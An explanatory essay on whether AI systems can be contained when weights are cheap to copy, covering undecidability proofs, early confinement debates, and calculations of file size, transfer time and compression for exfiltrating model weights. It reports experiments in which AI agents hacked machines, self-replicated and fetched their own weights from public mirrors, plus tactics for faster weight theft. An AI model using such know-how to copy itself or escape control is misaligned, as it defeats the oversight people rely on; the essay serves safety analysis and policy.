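# Can an AI system be contained when software is cheap and fast to copy?

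## What containment means and the argument from cheap copying

AI containment means keeping an artificial intelligence (AI) system within limits people set for it, and bringing it back within them if it gets out. Containment matters most for systems that could do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or speeding up the development of even more capable AI. Many writers think containment of such a system would fail because software is cheap and quick to copy. Whether they are right depends on what the system consists of, what counts as containing it, and how strong their claim is.

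### The parts of an AI system

A chatbot or a coding agent consists of weights, a scaffold and hardware. The weights are a file of numbers that a developer produces by training, which adjusts the numbers over a vast amount of text and other data until the model performs well. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model. It supplies instructions, keeps memory files and passes the model's commands to other programs, so the model can work as an agent, carrying out tasks that take many steps. The hardware is the computers that do the arithmetic, usually fitted with AI chips, which are processors built for training or running large models. Running a trained model to get output is called inference.

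Weights and scaffold are information, so anyone who has them can send copies across a network and keep the originals. Only the hardware is a physical object that stays where someone puts it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on dangerous capabilities, makes the same division in its definition of self-replication. An agent replicates itself when it sets up its model weights, application code and runtime environment (the supporting software) on other machines without human supervision. Under this definition, the other machines must already exist.

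A given system is also harder to locate than it looks. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that a single conversation with a language model can move between chips in different parts of the world, and that what a user takes for one agent is often a group of instances of several models. The paper adds that an agent's goals come from its prompts and accumulated memories as well as its training. A thief who copies only the weights therefore gets a model with the same abilities, but not necessarily an agent with the same goals.

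Plutonium, unlike software, cannot be copied, so inspectors can keep count of even a large stock. If 8 kilograms leave a store, the store is 8 kilograms short. The *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, calls this kind of bookkeeping a cornerstone of safeguards. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the agency's definition of the term as roughly the amount from which one cannot exclude the making of a nuclear explosive. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites an estimate of about 540 tons for the world's separated plutonium in 2020, some 67,000 times that quantity.

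Bookkeeping of that kind does not work for weights. After a theft the developer has as many files as before, and an inspector who destroys one stolen copy learns nothing about how many others exist. Even without a theft there is seldom a single original. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, writes that developers ordinarily run many instances of the weights on different hardware and save numerous snapshots during training. He therefore treats the verified deletion of a model as an unsolved problem. Chips resemble plutonium more than weights do, in that a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres.

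### Confinement, suppression and eradication

People use "containment" for at least three goals. *Confinement* means keeping a system on machines that its operator controls. *Suppression* means keeping the number or activity of escaped copies low without removing them all. *Eradication* means finding and deleting every escaped copy, including stored copies that are not running.

Public health has similar goals. The United States stopped the local spread of malaria in 1951, but travellers still bring in cases that doctors have to catch, so the disease is suppressed there. Health authorities call smallpox eradicated because it no longer infects anyone. But two laboratories still hold frozen stocks of the virus, which would count as surviving copies under the stricter definition used here for AI.

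Authors differ over which of these goals they call containment. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) uses the word for testing an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) without letting it tamper with its surroundings or the test results, which is close to confinement. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses it for halting an incident already under way. The system may survive, as long as it can no longer operate freely, and eliminating it is a separate, later task. The two tasks are kept separate because a system under attack might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, and if the authorities lift their emergency measures too early, they restore the conditions in which it spread.

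### Four things "it cannot be contained" may mean

The sentence can mean that containment is *impossible in principle*, because mathematics or physics rules it out however hard anyone tries. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue for a claim of this kind in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, using computability theory, the study of what no computer program can work out.

The claim that an AI system can't be contained can mean that containment is *infeasible*, or possible but more than any actor could or would do. Suppose someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model that runs on a handful of chips of a kind nobody monitors. Barnett judges that it could then become "effectively impossible" to stop people from using it. It is physically possible for a government to inspect every computer on Earth, but doing so would be too expensive and intrusive.

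On a weaker reading, containment is *hard* but works some of the time, and effort makes success more likely. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues found no existing software that met all their requirements for a safe test container, and no single technique that was enough. They still believed engineers could build such a container by layering existing techniques and adding a few new components.

Finally, containment may be *unverifiable*, meaning that nobody can confirm whether it has been achieved. A developer might delete every copy of a dangerous model but be unable to prove this to a rival state, which would then have to plan as though the model still existed.

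The choice among these readings affects what governments should prepare for. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 uses "loss of control" for cases where nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher bases a planning scheme on that distinction. Extremely costly cases call for a response plan, while impossible cases have to be prevented because no response would work. Gruetzemacher also argues that engineers can move a case from one category to the other, for example by fitting energy plants with physical shutdown controls that only people can operate. "Impossible" in this scheme therefore means impossible with existing infrastructure, which is a much weaker claim than mathematical impossibility.

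### The argument in numbered steps

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, gives a typical argument against containment. A system that can replicate could spread across the world's computers, hide what it is doing and resist attempts to shut it down, until people pass a "point of no return" after which they cannot restore control. The argument can be set out as the following premises.

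1. Whoever has access to a model's weights can copy them cheaply.
2. A copy can run on machines other than the original ones.
3. Copies can multiply faster than defenders find and remove them.
4. One surviving copy is enough to restart the spread.
5. Therefore containment fails.

Premise 3 compares two rates. Security researchers have long modelled malicious software as an epidemic with a reproduction number, as *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work. For an AI system, that number R would be the average number of new working copies that each running copy sets up before someone removes it. If each copy sets up new ones at a rate of b per day and defenders remove running copies at a rate of d per day, then R = b/d, and the number of copies after t days is proportional to e^((b − d)t). With b = 0.5 and d = 0.25, R is 2 and the number of copies doubles about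 every 2.8 days. If defenders raise d to 1, R falls to 0.5 and the number halves about every 1.4 days. Here b counts working installations on new hardware, and sending the file is only one step in making one, so Premise 3 can be false even if the transfer takes minutes.

Premise 4 is true only under certain conditions. A copy on a disk does nothing until some person or program starts it on suitable hardware. Once running, it spreads widely only if R is above 1 at that time. A surviving copy would be very dangerous if people had returned to their old habits after an outbreak, and less so if they had kept up their defences. In either case, eradication as defined above would have failed.

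The argument also has a gap, because none of its four premises implies that a copy gets out. Copying is cheap for someone who can access the file, and confinement largely means controlling who and what can access it. So far, the argument applies only to suppression and eradication. To apply to confinement as well, it needs another premise, that sooner or later somebody steals or publishes the weights, or the system itself sends them out. The later sections take up the steps as follows.

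| Step of the argument | Section |
|---|---|
| Conclusion 5, reached by mathematics without any premise about copying | Proofs that containment is impossible, and what they show |
| Premise 1: copying is cheap | How fast and cheaply a model can be copied and moved |
| Premise 2: copies can run elsewhere | What a copy needs in order to run |
| Premises 1 and 2, where the AI system does the copying | Experiments in which AI systems copied themselves |
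| The missing premise: a copy gets out | Keeping a model on the machines where it belongs |
| Premises 3 and 4, for ordinary malicious software | How self-spreading software has been stopped, and when it has not |
| Premises 3 and 4, for AI systems | Shutting down an AI system that has already spread |
| Decisions while the truth of the premises is unknown | Planning when nobody knows whether containment will hold |

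### Where the idea came from

Doubts about containment are older than the argument from copying, and they began with a worry about data leaks. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the program leaking the data to the program's owner. The program could write the data to a file that the owner can read. Less obviously, it could encode the data in the bill for its services, or vary its load on the machine so that a second program can read the message from changes in speed. Lampson called paths not intended for communication "covert channels".

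Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought this "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can carry a signal. The alternative was a trustworthy supervisor program that would make sure whatever went into each channel matched what the customer had specified. Any untrusted program that the confined one called would also have to be confined. If enforcing this was too burdensome, the customer could accept a limit on the rate of leakage instead. Lampson argued that such a supervisor was possible, but conceded that there was probably no rigorous way to list every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. In the terms used above, confinement is therefore hard and partly unverifiable.

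Lampson's note was about leaking data, not escaping programs, but weights are data, and the cap on leakage suits them fairly well. A covert channel of 100 bits per second could leak a short password in about a second, but would need some 2,500 years to leak a terabyte, roughly the size of the largest open models. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) applied Lampson's term to AI and proposed a protocol for stricter confinement, which he hoped might at least delay harm.

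In the meantime, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had claimed at a NASA-sponsored symposium that confinement would fail against a superior mind. The engineer Eric Drexler thought that people could keep superhuman machines behind rules or physical barriers and use their results safely. Vinge (1993) replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the captors' time, and over some years of such thinking, he argued, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. The example depends on speed of thought and persuasion, not on copying, and it assumes that the captors keep taking the advice.

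Five years later the same dispute arose on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology. On 9 December 1998, Atkins (1998) wrote that it seemed far-fetched that a superintelligence would break out "no matter what you do". Fabulich (1998) replied that it would not need to defeat the security, only to convince a few of the people who could let it out. Brown (1998) gave six reasons for pessimism, including that hardly any operating system had ever been free of serious security flaws and that the machine might give away valuable programs containing "seeds of itself". The remark about "seeds" is the closest the exchange came to an argument from copying.

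Yudkowsky (1998) added that physical tricks might defeat even perfect software, and that heavy safeguards would slow a project so much that less scrupulous groups would have an AI ten years earlier. In the same message he granted that "no matter what you do" might be too strong and that there might be a 5% chance of everything going right, which made his claim one about bad odds rather than impossibility. Atkins then proposed a sealed building with no link to any other computer and strict rules for the staff. Brown asked what such a machine would be for, since if people acted on its designs or advice, the output would itself be the way out. This objection was stronger than the ones about hacking because, under any confinement, people open more channels to a system the more they use it.

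The economist Robin Hanson had suggested watching many AIs in closed environments and releasing only those that behaved well. In a reply that day, Yudkowsky said anything that could safely be kept in such an environment was not the sort of AI to worry about. Under that definition, no successful confinement could count as evidence against the pessimistic view, because the confined system would not be the sort of AI at issue.

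The premise about copying came from a different literature, on what digital minds would be like. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) wrote that "artificial minds can be easily copied", "so long as there is hardware available to store them", and that, hardware aside, each extra copy would cost next to nothing. In another section, he suggested that a superintelligence on an isolated computer might talk its handlers into releasing it, but he did not connect this to copying. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) repeated the hardware condition in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They expected the number of such minds to grow exponentially or faster "until limited by other constraints", and focused on the moral claims of so large a population. Later writers on containment often assumed that copies would be cheap but left out the hardware condition,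 on which premise 2 depends.

By 2026 the pessimistic view was more or less the accepted one. According to *Reachability, Not Observation*, the working conclusion of the containment literature is that a capable AI in a box will escape. But the literature is not that uniform, as Babcock and colleagues had said their own approach "seems feasible".

### One system or a capability

Containing a system means controlling the files from one training project, while containing a capability means preventing anyone from building another system that can do the same things. Neither guarantees the other. Even if defenders deleted every copy of an escaped model, a second laboratory could train its equivalent the following year. Vinge thought that laws against such machines would merely ensure that somebody else got them first, and Bostrom expected superintelligence to arrive eventually if it was feasible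 at all.

The technical trend helps newcomers. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 10,000 chips to train today, an equally capable one would need about 370 of the same chips in three years at the slow end of that range, and less than one at the fast end. The range is too wide to say much about dates, but at either rate, containing one dangerous system keeps its abilities from others only for a limited period.

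Barnett therefore aims to control the capability at the training stage, where this is easiest. *The Closing Window* describes a plan in which states would prohibit training above a set amount of computation and gather AI chips into monitored data centres. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but running it afterwards takes only a few.

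## Proofs that containment is impossible, and what they show

Alfonseca and colleagues make the best-known argument that containment is impossible in principle. They start from a 1930s result about what one computer program can determine about another. If their argument is sound, it applies equally to a machine that is never copied.

### The halting problem

Some programs eventually stop, such as one that adds two numbers, and others run forever, such as one whose only instruction is "go back to this instruction". The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will stop. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved independently that no general method can do this correctly in every case. Computer scientists call such yes-or-no problems undecidable.

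Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, explains why the obvious ways to tell whether a program will ever stop fail. Running the program and waiting doesn't settle the question, because a program still running after a million steps might stop on the next one. Watching for repetition detects some programs that never stop, since a machine that returns to exactly an earlier state must be in a loop, but it misses programs that run forever without repeating a state, such as one that writes another zero into an unlimited memory at every step.

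Ruling out every method takes a different argument. Suppose a tester could always correctly predict whether a program stops. A programmer could then write a program that runs the tester on the program's own description and does the opposite of the prediction. If the prediction is that it stops, the program loops forever, and if the prediction is that it runs forever, the program stops. Either prediction is wrong, so there is no perfect tester. The argument shows that every tester fails on at least one program, but not that it fails on many programs, or on any program that someone would want to run.

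### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program R, takes the state of the world as its input D, and acts on the world according to the output. They call the machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that R will harm people, and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy needs a harm-detector that classifies running R on D as harmful or harmless, and a switch that blocks the harmful runs. The proof concerns the detector because the switch is easy to build.

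1. Suppose a detector gives the right answer, in finite time, for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I and, once T has finished, does something that harms people.
3. Running T harms nobody, because T only calculates and has no contact with the outside world. The new program therefore does harm if T stops, and only if T stops.
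4. Give the new program to the detector. "Harmful" means that T stops on I, and "harmless" means that T runs forever.
5. The detector has now solved the halting problem, which is impossible. So no perfect harm-detector exists.

The proof covers programs in general. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any other program, because both it and the world it deals with are arbitrarily complex. They also assume that it has at least one harmful action available. They conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm solves every case of it.

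The paper's claim is weaker than its title. In the 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues mentioned the major proposals for containment and then called "such containment" impossible in principle. In the 2021 abstract, they changed the phrase to "total containment." They also grant that an approximate detector may exist, though at best it would have "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate." They point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day with good reason. They doubt that the same practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence, but say that computability theory cannot settle the question.

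### All programs and one program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* in February 2021, after popular accounts had presented the original paper as showing that nobody could design complex AI without unintended consequences. The response's main point is that the theorem concerns a procedure for all programs, whereas engineers want to know about a particular one. Pythagoras's theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable, and engineers reason successfully about far larger programs, in some cases with machine-checked proofs.

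This is right about the theorem, but it does not refute the assumption about simulation. If one fixed program can run any other program given to it as input, then predicting what it does on every input is as hard as predicting what every program does. A coding agent that executes whatever code it writes or downloads is fairly close to such a program. CSER therefore adds that builders could design an AI not to execute arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, but people choose their calculations for reasons, and a useful machine presumably would too.

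Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software behaves as specified, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. They think a machine under such restrictions could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgement about what useful machines need, not part of the proof. They also stress that a superintelligence would be written in a language capable of expressing any program, but the harmless printing program can be written in the same language and is just as predictable.

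A problem can be undecidable in general and still be solvable in particular cases, as one of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples shows. A "busy beaver" is the machine that leaves the most symbols on its tape before it stops, among all machines with the same number of internal states. No general algorithm can recognise busy beavers, and in 2021 mathematicians knew them for certain only below five states. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that each size may still have a solution, although the methods must become more complex without limit as the size grows. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine that stops runs for longer than the existing record of 47,176,870 steps.

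In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no test can sort arbitrary AI models into those that behave as people want and those that do not. They conclude that the design should guarantee good behaviour and force the system to reach a final state after a finite number of steps. A time limit is enough to make the system stop, since anyone can find out whether a program stops within an hour by running it for an hour. But a program that stops on time can still do harm. With a time limit, a tester can find out what the system does on a given input by running it in isolation, but there are far too many possible inputs to try them all.

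### Cautious checkers

The definition of "containable" requires a detector that blocks every harmful run and allows every harmless one, and the proof depends on both requirements. Without the second, a detector could prevent all harm by blocking everything. A more useful detector would allow a program only when it has a proof that the program is safe. The theorem implies that this detector must sometimes refuse a harmless program or fail to reach a verdict on it, but it never has to allow a harmful one.

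As Evans notes, makers of antivirus software face the same choice. They accept some false alarms and some missed viruses because customers dislike too many of either. The operator of a dangerous AI system might accept many false alarms. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) discusses a scheme in which the AI must attach a formal proof of safety to each action before taking it. Checking a finished proof is quick, but the AI cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long or complex for the checker.

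Defining harm is a greater difficulty than the mathematics. A checker can prove only what somebody has stated precisely, and nobody has a precise statement of "does not harm people". Alfonseca and colleagues assume one for the sake of argument. Evans sees the same problem with malicious software. Evans finds no theoretical reason why a program that watches behaviour could not be perfect, but finds it hard to define malice without also forbidding useful behaviour.

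### Finite machines

The halting proof also relies on unlimited memory, which no physical computer has. A machine with finite memory can be in only finitely many states. If it has run for more steps than it has states, it must have repeated one, and it will never stop. In theory, therefore, the halting problem is solvable for every real computer. Evans works through the example of a very simple computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, which has 2^131,072 possible states. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. This method is therefore infeasible in practice.

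Gumbau Mezquita responds to the argument that real machines are finite with two results. First, exhaustive search can decide whether a safety property holds for one fixed finite system, but the problem belongs to a class for which computer scientists expect no method that is fast in the worst case. Second, no algorithm can decide, for every safety property, whether it holds on all possible finite systems. This follows from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Both results are less discouraging than they sound, because the worst case may not arise in practice, as Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges, and an operator wants a certificate for its own machines, not every possible machine.

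A critic could reply that a system able to rewrite itself might turn into any of those other machines. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under broad conditions, no algorithm can tell in advance whether a system's safety status will survive its next change to itself. This theorem, too, is about all systems at once, and an operator can avoid its conditions by permitting only a fixed list of modifications. The operator can also halt the system after each change and check the new version, though this interrupts service. Testing alone is weaker, because for any schedule of finite tests, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of systems that pass every test and misbehave on some untried input. Gumbau Mezquita leaves whether a real system would ever behave this way as an empirical question.

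### Prediction and isolation

So far, containment has meant predicting what a system will do, but physical isolation requires no prediction. If an operator puts a computer inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and runs no cable out of it, they do not need to know what the program will calculate. Alfonseca and colleagues mention this option and object only that it gives up the benefits of the machine. Their proof also depends on isolation in step 3, where T is harmless because it has no contact with the world.

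Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) describes the result more exactly. It defines "uncontainability" as the inability to recognise a superintelligence's intent ahead of time and thereby prevent it from harming people. Under that definition, the theorem holds but has no bearing on confinement.

A different objection comes from *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024), which argues that a contained machine must not leak dangerous information, either in its output or while it runs. A machine could write a secret into its memory, erase it and then print a harmless answer, and anyone watching the memory would have the secret. This resembles Lampson's covert channels. Alfonseca and colleagues appeal at one point to Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to every non-trivial property of what a program outputs. Fox points out that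 the theorem does not cover properties that depend on how the program works, and concludes that whether containment is decidable is an open question, though Fox suspects that it is not.

The objection is weaker than Fox supposes, because the five-step proof starts directly from the halting problem and never uses Rice's theorem. But the objection does show a weakness in step 3, since T might leak something while it runs. Evans has the same problem in a parallel proof about viruses, where T might itself be infectious. Heّ solves it by isolating T, redirecting everything it writes to a temporary copy of the file system that disappears when T finishes, and the proof then works.

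### Cohen's theorems on computer viruses

Computer virus researchers had proposed isolation some thirty years earlier. Fred Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly altered. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that perfect detection is undecidable by adapting Turing's proof about halting to infection. Suppose a perfect virus detector exists, and a program runs it on the program's own code. If the detector labels the program a virus, the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If the detector labels it not a virus, the program infects another file, so it is a virus.

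By a similar argument, no algorithm can always tell whether two altered versions of a virus are equivalent. But Cohen also stressed that for any particular virus, there is a detector that can catch it. The sample virus in the paper marks infected files with the line 1234567, so a scanner that looks for this line will find the virus. An attacker who knows about the scanner changes the line to 123456, and the defender then has to respond.

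Detection matters because removal depends on it. While a system keeps running, the virus can reinfect newly cleaned programs. Cohen thought removal would probably fail unless the cleaning program spread faster than the virus or operators suspended some services. This is an early form of the comparison of rates in premise 3.

A second result, from *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), is that a virus can spread without limit if users share information, they can pass on what they receive, and their computers can run any received information as a program. An infection can then reach everyone connected to the starting point by a chain of sharing of any length (the "transitive closure" of sharing). If Alice shares files with Bob and Bob shares files with Carol, a virus can get from Alice to Carol even if they have never exchanged anything. In five trial attacks on a shared university computer, Cohen's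 virus gained full control of the system in under an hour each time, and in under 30 minutes on average.

The theorem gives the furthest a virus could spread but does not predict that it will spread that far. It also does not cover what a copy needs to run once it has arrived. Some of Cohen's viruses took up less than 100 bytes and could run wherever an ordinary program could, which is not true of a large AI model.

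If any of the three conditions fails, a virus cannot spread as far. If users are divided into groups that exchange nothing, an infection can reach at most one group. A mail system that can only display messages, never run them, cannot catch a virus. Administrators can also cap the number of times information may pass from one user to another. But only complete isolation was provably safe, and Cohen called it "unacceptable if we wish to benefit from the work of others".

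Compromises turned out to be unstable. Tracing exactly which information has influenced which file takes impractically long on a large system, so workable rules rely on cautious approximations. Each error blocks a file that somebody was entitled to use. Cohen argued that such a system becomes steadily less useful for sharing and tends towards isolation. The same could happen to an AI system behind a cautious checker if its operators add a restriction after each scare and never remove one.

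### Usefulness and risk

None of the proofs therefore rules out isolation, and the remaining argument against it is that it makes the machine less useful. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Fox cites, had proposed keeping advanced AI in a simulated world until people understood its behaviour. Chalmers also recognised that if no information about the real world may pass between the machine and its users, the machine cannot help with any real problem. Fox concludes that a completely contained machine is pointless in practice, which brings back Brown's 1998 objection that any output people act on is itself a way out.

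Writers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Vinge dismissed confinement as impractical. Yampolskiy, whom Alfonseca and colleagues quote, held that people should never let an AI out of its box, and suggested limiting it to yes-or-no answers. An AI limited this way could still be of some use. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one of about a million possibilities, which is enough to pick a promising material from a long list but not to transmit a program of any significant size.

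Letting a confined AI communicate more generally makes it both more useful and more risky, but usefulness and risk need not grow at the same rate. How they compare depends largely on whether people can check an answer without trusting its source. A mathematician can run a confined machine's proof through a small checking program and then use the theorem with little worry. If the machine proposes a new drug, its users must either trust it or spend years on trials. A narrow communication channel could therefore be quite valuable in some fields and almost useless in others.

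Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, distinguish light, medium and heavy containment and want developers to choose a level according to the threat. They also warn that researchers may disable an important protection if it gets in the way of their work, so a container designed to be very secure can be less secure in use. They see containment as a temporary tool for testing systems while developers work on making them safe in other ways. Isolation then sacrifices much less, because a system under test does not have to do useful work.

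### Which "cannot" the proofs support

The proofs show that no detector can, even in principle, sort every possible program into harmful and harmless without error. They do not show that confinement, suppression or eradication is impossible, since an operator might achieve each of these without such a detector. However, Cohen's undecidability result means that no scanner can be guaranteed to recognise every possible variant of an escaped program, which makes eradication harder to confirm.

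The theorems support the claim that safety can't be verified more than they support the other readings, but they only partly support the pessimist's case. Any checker that never passes a harmful program must fail to certify some harmless ones, so an operator could have a safe system that that checker can't confirm is safe. The theorems don't establish whether a given AI system is one of these programs, and its builders can influence this through its design.

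The argument from usefulness suggests that containment is infeasible. Any competent laboratory could seal a computer in a room permanently, but a laboratory that had spent billions on the system inside would probably not keep it sealed for long.

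## How fast and cheaply a model can be copied and moved

Premise 1 of the argument from copying is that anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them cheaply. This is true of every current model, but copying can take anywhere from a fraction of a second to a day or more, depending mostly on the size of the file and whether the copy includes the weights.

### The size of the file

Each number in a weights file, or parameter, takes up a certain number of bits. Eight bits make a byte, so:

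size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A small model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, a common precision for training, and 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

The leading open-weight model of late 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them at a time. It is a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each piece of text through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The file must still contain all of the experts, because the next word may need different ones. The formula gives a file size of 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits.

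The real file is close to the lower figure. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and its official description of K3, *Kimi K3*, lists 4-bit weights. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, by qtum, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives the size of a lossless version of K3 as 1,454 gibibytes, or about 1.56 terabytes. This is more than 1.4 terabytes because some parts stay at 16 bits and the 4-bit format needs extra scaling numbers. Barnett put the top open models at around 1 terabyte, which is now a little low but still a convenient round number.

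### Transfer time

The time a transfer takes is the file's size in bits divided by the connection's bandwidth in bits per second. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 100 megabits per second takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

| What moves | Size | 100 megabits/s | 1 gigabit/s | 10 gigabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27-billion-parameter model, 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 11 seconds |
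| 27-billion-parameter model, 16 bits | 54 GB | 1.2 hours | 7 minutes | 43 seconds |
| A round terabyte | 1 TB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| Kimi K3, lossless | 1.56 TB | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |

These are best cases, since connections seldom run at their full rated speed for hours. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Palisade Research in which AI agents copied a model of about 119 gigabytes from one machine to another. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection could carry that file in 16 minutes. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, because the agent also had to get into the machine, install software and start the model. Some attempts failed because the transfer timed out.

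Transfer time also affects how fast copies can multiply. Suppose everyone who receives the K3 file sends it to one new machine at a time over a 1-gigabit connection. The number of files then doubles every 3.5 hours and passes 1,000 after about 35 hours. Peer-to-peer software, which forwards pieces of a file as they arrive, would be faster. However, this calculation counts stored files, while R depends on running copies.

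### The price of a copy

In the mid-2020s, list prices at the big cloud companies were roughly $20 a month to store a terabyte and $100 to send one out over the internet. At those rates, sending out a file the size of Kimi K3 would cost about $160, and storing it would cost about $30 a month. Even if those prices tripled, copying the model would still be cheap compared with running it. Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s, the AI chips that ran their 119-gigabyte model, at $5 to $8 an hour. For $160, someone could rent those two chips for 20 to 32 hours, and K3 needs far more hardware.

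An intruder can avoid these costs. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, which the researchers built and tested on an isolated network. The worm ran its language model on the machines it had captured, so each further infection cost the attacker nothing. The owners of those machines would pay for the electricity and network traffic.

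### Lower precision

Quantisation shrinks a weights file by rounding each parameter to one of a smaller set of values. A 16-bit parameter can take 65,536 values but a 4-bit parameter only 16, so parameters that differed slightly become identical. Rounding a finished model usually makes it somewhat worse, but a developer can avoid much of the damage by simulating the rounding during training, which lets the model adapt to it. Moonshot AI did this in the later stages of training K3, so someone who takes the 4-bit file loses little or no performance.

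Rounding K3 further does reduce its quality. The uploader qtum compared several versions by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and a perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely continuations.

| Version of Kimi K3 | Size | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Lossless | 1.56 TB | 1.35 |
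| Experts at about 1.6 bits per parameter | 0.58 TB | 1.92 |
| The same, without 64 of the 896 experts in each layer | 0.54 TB | 1.96 |
| Experts at about 1.1 bits per parameter | 0.50 TB | about 500,000 |

The last version is useless. Its format keeps only the sign of each parameter, plus one shared magnitude for every block of 128. Deleting whole experts did much less harm, and the difference between 1.92 and 1.96 is within the margin of error. K3 uses its experts very unevenly, so losing the rarely used experts hardly matters. In one layer, the busiest expert handled more than a thousand times as much text as the least busy one.

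Rounding to 1.6 bits therefore cuts the transfer over a 1-gigabit connection from 3.5 hours to 1.3. It is less clear how much ability the rounding destroys. The test used only about 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of Wikipedia text, and a perplexity as low as 1.35 suggests that the full model had memorised much of it, so some of the measured loss may be forgotten Wikipedia articles. But the test could also understate the damage, because an agent working through a task of several hundred steps can fail after one bad step, and a short prediction test would not reveal that.

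*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compressing a model's weights more strongly could let a thief send them out of a data centre in days instead of months. A theft can take months, rather than the hours shown in the table above, if the thief has only a slow channel or the operator limits outgoing traffic.

### Copies that leave the weights behind

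If a model's weights are public, an agent can send just its scaffold to a new machine and download the weights there. In most of the successful runs that Air and colleagues describe, the agent sent the weights directly, but in a smaller fraction it noticed, without anyone suggesting it, that the same model was on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there. The sender's connection then no longer limits the speed of spread, because a large public site does the uploading. The copy depends on that site only during the download. Hugging Face could remove the file, but thousands of people may already have it, and any of them could post it elsewhere. An agent running on a closed model cannot use this method.

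An agent can also run without its own copy of the weights by renting access to a model over the internet. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became popular in early 2026, defines each agent by a few text files containing its instructions, personality and notes. These files total about 50 kilobytes, about 30 million times smaller than Kimi K3, and the rest of the program is free to download. Some writers on AI safety call agents that spread by copying such files "personality self-replicators".

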